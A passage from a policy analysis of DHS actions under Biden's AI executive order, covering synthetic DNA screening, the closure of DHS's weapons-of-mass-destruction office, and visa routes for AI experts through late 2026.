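Open models were also contentious, as they had been with the Board. Axios linked the report to security officials' warnings that such models would help people engineer pathogens. Callahan told Nover that the report had not focused on open models and that she cared more about what data went into a model. Her view fits the recommendation on sensitive data, but it does not settle what to do about an open model that already contains such data, since its developer cannot recall the copies.

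### Testing the sellers of synthetic DNA

Biden's second task for DHS in this field concerned synthetic DNA, which laboratories routinely buy made to order from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders checks whether the DNA could be dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate. Biden was concerned that AI could make misuse of synthetic DNA much more likely, so he told the White House science office to write a screening framework. He also told agencies that fund research to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that followed it.

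Subsection 4.4(b)(iv) required DHS to develop a way to stress-test how well suppliers screen their orders. Testing is the only way to show whether a supplier that promises to screen orders would stop a suspicious one.

The science office released its framework on 29 April 2024, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. The DHS framework was therefore due in late October, when the White House's anniversary list included an "initial" version. The list is reasonable evidence that DHS wrote something, but it is unclear whether the department published it or tested any suppliers. The duty to send the White House annual reports on the results ended with the order in January 2025.

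Others soon asked for much the same thing. In July 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the Biden framework for letting suppliers vouch for themselves and called for audits and stress tests (ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, 2025). In November, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) urged the government to support developing and piloting such tests. Any working scheme DHS had by then had not met the need.

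The screening policy outlasted Biden's order. On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* reports that he wanted the new version to include enforcement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the policy's momentum partly to bipartisan security concerns and industry support.

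The replacement took 18 months. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes the national policy that the government issued on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, until about 11 October 2027.

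王 presents this as the first compulsory version, which is a little too strong because the 2024 framework already made screening a condition of federal research money. The bigger change is that the government will now check suppliers instead of taking their word. That job has gone to NIST, not DHS. Drew Endy of Stanford called this real progress but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to put the policy into practice in the time allowed.

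The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap with legislation that is already drafted. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials had asked Congress to make screening mandatory in an open letter of 3 June (GEN, 2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports screening but considers it one tool among many, and also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

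Realistic testing is still some way off. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) hope that by 2030 about 90% of suppliers will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### How the 2024 judgement has held up

After publication, a DHS spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the office would look for ways to carry out its recommendations through existing federal groups and would add AI to its regular threat assessments. Callahan said the office was working on an implementation plan, but it is unclear whether the office finished it. Some of the office's ideas have advanced elsewhere. The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025 but kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among the institute's responsibilities. The customer checks in the new DNA policy also resemble what the office wanted for high-risk tools, though they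 came from the separate screening framework.

Callahan's "not yet" soon looked out of date. In May 2025, about a year after DHS delivered its report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July. In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that leading models could outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work.

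These assessments do not show that AI has enabled an attack. The two companies acted out of uncertainty, and, as Ali pointed out in 2024, good advice does not by itself produce a weapon. But the assessments do suggest that there was less time to set standards than the five years estimated. The office was right to expect models to improve, and its remarks about their high error rates now seem out of date.

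Outside experts still see large gaps in the government's defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some kinds of biological threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, also discusses "critical gaps" in the handling of biological risks from general-purpose AI. Sherwood-Randall was Biden's homeland security adviser when DHS delivered its report.

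### The end of the office

The office was already in danger while it was writing the report. DHS had formed it in 2018 from two existing offices, and its legal authorisation came up for renewal in 2023. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* reports that Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal. Congress granted an extension, and Callahan cited the AI report as proof of the office's value.

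The Trump administration still proposed breaking up the office, which then had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. In February 2026 Representative Andy Ogles introduced a bill to keep the office going until 28 February 2027, according to Congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026). Congress instead accepted the administration's proposal in the department's 2026 spending law, but rejected nine other significant changes the administration wanted, according to Legis1.

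By May the office no longer existed. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reports that DHS divided its functions, money and staff among other parts of the department, with a civil service coordinator to oversee the work. Training went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Coyle thinks some of the moves make sense, such as giving radiation scanners to the customs agency that uses them at ports. But he expects a coordinator to have much less influence than an assistant secretary.

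DHS is still working on biological threats. In September 2026, officials from its Science and Technology Directorate said that new technologies were forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham, 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). The directorate plans new testing sites, industry partnerships and staff to lead the work (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). These plans concern detection, and it is unclear which part of DHS, if any, is now responsible for updating the 2024 assessment of AI models.

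## What did DHS do to attract AI experts through immigration?

DHS published a guide for AI experts, clarified who could use several existing visas and finished a large revision of the H-1B work visa rules. Congress sets the visa categories and annual limits, so DHS could not create more visas, and Biden could only tell officials to apply existing law faster and more generously.

Executive Order 14110 addressed immigration because much of the country's AI talent comes from abroad. International students make up 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields, according to Brookings' *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership*. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 69% of US-based AI researchers called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good research.

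### The routes and who controls them

Biden named five routes for DHS to improve. A green card is permission to live in the country permanently.

| Route | Who can use it | What it gives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-1A | People of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics | Temporary work, renewable indefinitely | No annual cap, but a high standard of proof |
| EB-1 | People of extraordinary ability, outstanding professors and researchers, and some multinational managers | Green card | Annual and per-country caps |
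| EB-2 | People with advanced degrees or exceptional ability | Green card | Annual and per-country caps |
| H-1B | Graduates in jobs that need specialised knowledge | Temporary work, usually for up to six years | 85,000 new visas a year, with a lottery; universities and some research bodies are exempt |
| International Entrepreneur Rule | Founders of start-ups with substantial American investment or grants | Temporary permission to stay and run the company | Not a visa, and no direct path to a green card |

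An EB-2 applicant normally needs an employer, who must first test whether a suitable American worker is available. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of DHS, can drop both requirements by granting a national interest waiver if the applicant's work is important to the country and the applicant is well placed to do it.

DHS shared the work with the State and Labor Departments. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, required the State Department, whose consulates issue visas, to consider letting more people renew visas without leaving the country. It also had to consider shortening the list of skills that require some exchange visitors to go home for two years. The Labor Department had 45 days to ask the public which occupations were short of workers. Employers hiring in occupations on its shortage list can skip a certification process that takes up to 800 days.

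By May 2024, the State Department had started a trial of domestic visa renewals for H-1B workers and sent a new skills list to the White House for review, while the Labor Department was still collecting comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Agency Response to AI Order Lags Despite Head Start* (2024).

### What DHS delivered

DHS and State had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to take steps to speed up visa processing. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) counted every 90-day task as complete. In April, USCIS said it had streamlined petitions to work and study, but Bloomberg Law's account of that claim has no figures, so it is hard to tell how much time AI experts saved. DHS also did not control wait times for consular appointments.

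The guide for AI experts was due on 27 February. It appeared on AI.gov as *Bring your AI Skills to the U.S.* and lists ten visa categories with a one-line description of who might use each, plus links to more information in English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Russian. Biden had asked for a "clear and comprehensive guide". The page is clear, but readers must follow the links to get comprehensive information. The page omits the International Entrepreneur Rule and does not mention that some EB-2 applicants don't need an employer to sponsor them.

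DHS also had to publish a report by the same date on how AI experts had used the immigration system through September 2023. Axios' *The latest AI executive order deadlines* (2024) reported on the day of the deadline that DHS had published information for experts, but not whether this included the data. Good figures would have been hard to produce because USCIS sorts petitions by visa category, so a machine-learning researcher and a chemist who both apply for O-1A visas are counted in the same total.

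The policy changes for experts and founders were due to start by 27 April 2024. USCIS had already revised its guidance on how scientists and engineers could qualify for O-1A visas and national interest waivers by early 2022, when the White House announced the measures in *Biden-Harris Administration Actions to Attract STEM Talent and Strengthen our Economy* (2022). In April 2024, USCIS said it had clarified its policies on O-1, EB-1, EB-2 and founders, but it did not respond when Bloomberg Law asked about its recent steps.

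USCIS made a more definite change in January 2025, in the last weeks of Biden's term, when it updated its guidance on the evidence that O-1 applicants can use, particularly in emerging technologies such as AI (Ballard Spahr, 2025). This was long after the April 2024 deadline, but that deadline was only for starting such changes.

Such guidance matters because it reaches the officers who decide cases. Noah Klug, an immigration lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that officers rely on the agency's policy manual rather than on high-level documents such as executive orders.

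DHS had also proposed its H-1B changes a week before the order, on 23 October 2023, and it later finished them in two parts. In February 2024 it gave each person one chance in the lottery, however many employers had entered them, which removed the incentive to arrange multiple entries. The main rule followed on 18 December 2024 and took effect on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump revoked the order. It made H-1B visas more accessible to founders who own their companies and widened the exemption from the cap for research organisations. It also required officers, in most cases, to respect an earlier approval when an employer asked to extend a visa and the facts had not changed.

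Biden asked DHS only to consider a rule to improve the last stage of getting a green card from inside the United States. DHS does not appear to have proposed one before he left office.

In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden repeated the general instruction to attract AI talent. BAL's *Biden issues AI memorandum one year after AI executive order* reports that he told DHS, State and Defense to use all available legal authorities to bring in people with AI expertise quickly.

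### One researcher's options

A student from India who finished a doctorate in machine learning at an American university in May 2024 would have had about three years to find a longer-term way to stay. A student visa allows one year of work after graduation, plus two more for science and technology graduates.

A technology company could enter the researcher in the H-1B lottery each spring. In 2024 employers entered more than 420,000 people for 85,000 visas, or about five people for each visa. With a one-in-five chance each year, the researcher would have a 49% chance of winning at least once in three tries (1 − 0.8³). The researcher's real chances were somewhat better, because people with American graduate degrees get a second draw if they lose the first. The researcher could also have avoided the lottery by taking a job at a university.

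The O-1A visa was the main alternative in industry. A researcher with well-cited papers and a prize or two had a reasonable case under the 2022 guidance, and the January 2025 update clarified which evidence would count. The new H-1B rule also helped researchers who wanted to start a company, but only after they won the lottery.

None of this did much to help people get permanent residence. The researcher could apply for an EB-1 green card or a national interest waiver without an employer, and USCIS might approve the petition. But Congress limits how many green cards people from any one country can receive each year, and demand from India and China far exceeds the limit. Law360's *How AI Executive Order Aims To Compete For Foreign Talent* calls the resulting process a "10- to 20-year odyssey". A classmate born in Germany with the same publications would usually have a much shorter wait. Divyansh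 Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Axios that even an Indian winner of a Nobel or Turing prize would probably have to wait a couple of years.

### Did more experts come?

The clearest increase in petitions came before the order. Bloomberg Law reports that after the guidance of early 2022, O-1 petitions rose by nearly 30% that year and petitions for national interest waivers by 50%. This suggests that clearer guidance can lead to more petitions, so DHS's later updates plausibly helped too.

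The order's own effect is hard to isolate. Petitions were already rising when Biden signed it. The H-1B lottery had also become much more crowded, with more than twice as many people entered in 2024 as three years earlier, and this alone pushed employers towards other visas. Bob Webber, an immigration lawyer, compared the shift to "water trying to find the low spot". The January 2025 guidance and the main H-1B rule came so late that any effect they had would show up mostly in decisions under Trump, mixed with the effects of his own changes.

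More petitions do not necessarily mean more approvals, either. Kelli Duehning of the immigration firm BAL said in May 2024 that officers were generally reviewing cases favourably but still denying some and asking for more evidence in others, and that this made it hard to call the policy a success. Jason Susser, another immigration lawyer, described clients with similar profiles getting opposite decisions. Lawyers blamed the inconsistency on officers who lacked the expertise to judge qualifications in AI, a problem for which Biden's order included no remedy.

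The number of H-1B visas available outside the exempt institutions was fixed at 85,000, so a better lottery could only change who got them.

### The case for and against

Supporters argue that people who come on these visas create companies and jobs. Oschinski (2025) reports that two-thirds of the top American AI start-ups have an immigrant founder, and that an estimated 72% of those founders first came on student visas. Kraus adds that other countries are competing for the same people: China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers, and Britain set up a £54 million fund to recruit researchers.

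The main objection is that foreign workers take jobs from Americans or lower their pay. Trump's 2025 proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, describes a company that reportedly cut 1,000 jobs after the government approved it for more than 1,100 H-1B workers. It also cites American IT staff who said they had to train their replacements. Trump argued that the large number of relatively low-paid H-1B workers did the most harm to people early in their careers.

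Kraus accepts that the trade-off is real but says the size of the harm is hard to predict, and that restrictions may lead companies to hire abroad instead. Trump's argument is strongest against the H-1B, which covers many ordinary technology jobs. It is much weaker against the O-1A and EB-1, since few entry-level workers compete with people at the top of their field. The national interest waiver falls in between, because it skips the test of whether an American could do the job.

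Some critics also worry about espionage, particularly by researchers from China. Kraus thinks only a tiny fraction of them would steal secrets and suggests better vetting and cybersecurity at AI companies.

Others thought DHS was doing too little but mostly blamed Congress. David Bier of the libertarian Cato Institute said the agencies "might be at the limit" of what they could do for these categories within existing law. DHS still had some room to act. For example, Webber suggested that it could presume that anyone with an O-1 visa met the standard for a national interest waiver. But a larger change, such as the Federation of American Scientists' proposed visa for AI founders who hire at least five Americans in their first year, would need legislation.

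### What remains in late 2026

All five routes still exist, but the Trump administration has made several of them more expensive or less certain. It has not replaced Biden's instructions on AI talent with its own. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said before taking office that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy."

The biggest dispute is over the H-1B visa. Trump required a $100,000 payment with new petitions from 21 September 2025 (White House, *H-1B FAQ*, 2025). USCIS later explained that the payment applied to people outside the country without a valid H-1B visa (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*). DHS can waive it in the national interest (Gibson Dunn, *Immigration Task Force*).

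A federal court struck down the payment in June 2026, according to ABIL (2026), a newsletter for business immigration lawyers. Trump extended it for another year in September, but on 30 September a judge in a separate case blocked agencies from enforcing it until they had held a public consultation. Only about 700 people had made the payment by then.

In August DHS also proposed an ordinary regulation that would charge employers $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the cap, including petitions for graduates already in the country.

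DHS has also changed the lottery to give better odds to people whose pay is high for their occupation, under a rule it finalised in December 2025. This favours experience more than AI skill. Kraus points out that a well-paid event planner could outrank an early-career AI engineer.

In September 2026 DHS proposed to end the 60-day period in which H-1B and O-1 workers who lose a job can look for a new employer. In October USCIS proposed to delete the requirement in Biden's H-1B rule that officers defer to earlier approvals. Neither proposal was final by early November.

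A student finishing the same doctorate now might face a problem before the lottery. In July DHS finalised a four-year limit on student stays, which is shorter than many doctorates, but a court suspended it the day before it was due to take effect. In October DHS proposed charging universities $70,000 for each graduate's first work permit after a degree.

The O-1A and the national interest waiver may now be more valuable to AI companies. On 8 October the Labor Department stopped processing labor certifications, which most employer-sponsored green cards require, for Microsoft, Adobe and six other companies. A Microsoft researcher who qualifies for EB-1 as a person of extraordinary ability, or for a national interest waiver, can apply for a green card without a labor certification.

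These routes have become harder in other ways. Since August, USCIS officers have been able to deny an application that lacks required initial evidence without first asking the applicant for it. The same month, the State Department warned that EB-1 green cards for Indians might run out before the fiscal year ended.

Trump's Gold Card programme for wealthy immigrants also uses the EB-1 category and the EB-2 waiver, according to EY's *USCIS releases new form and instructions to petition for an immigrant visa* (2025). Applicants pay $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee for faster approval, but those from India or China may still wait years for the green card.
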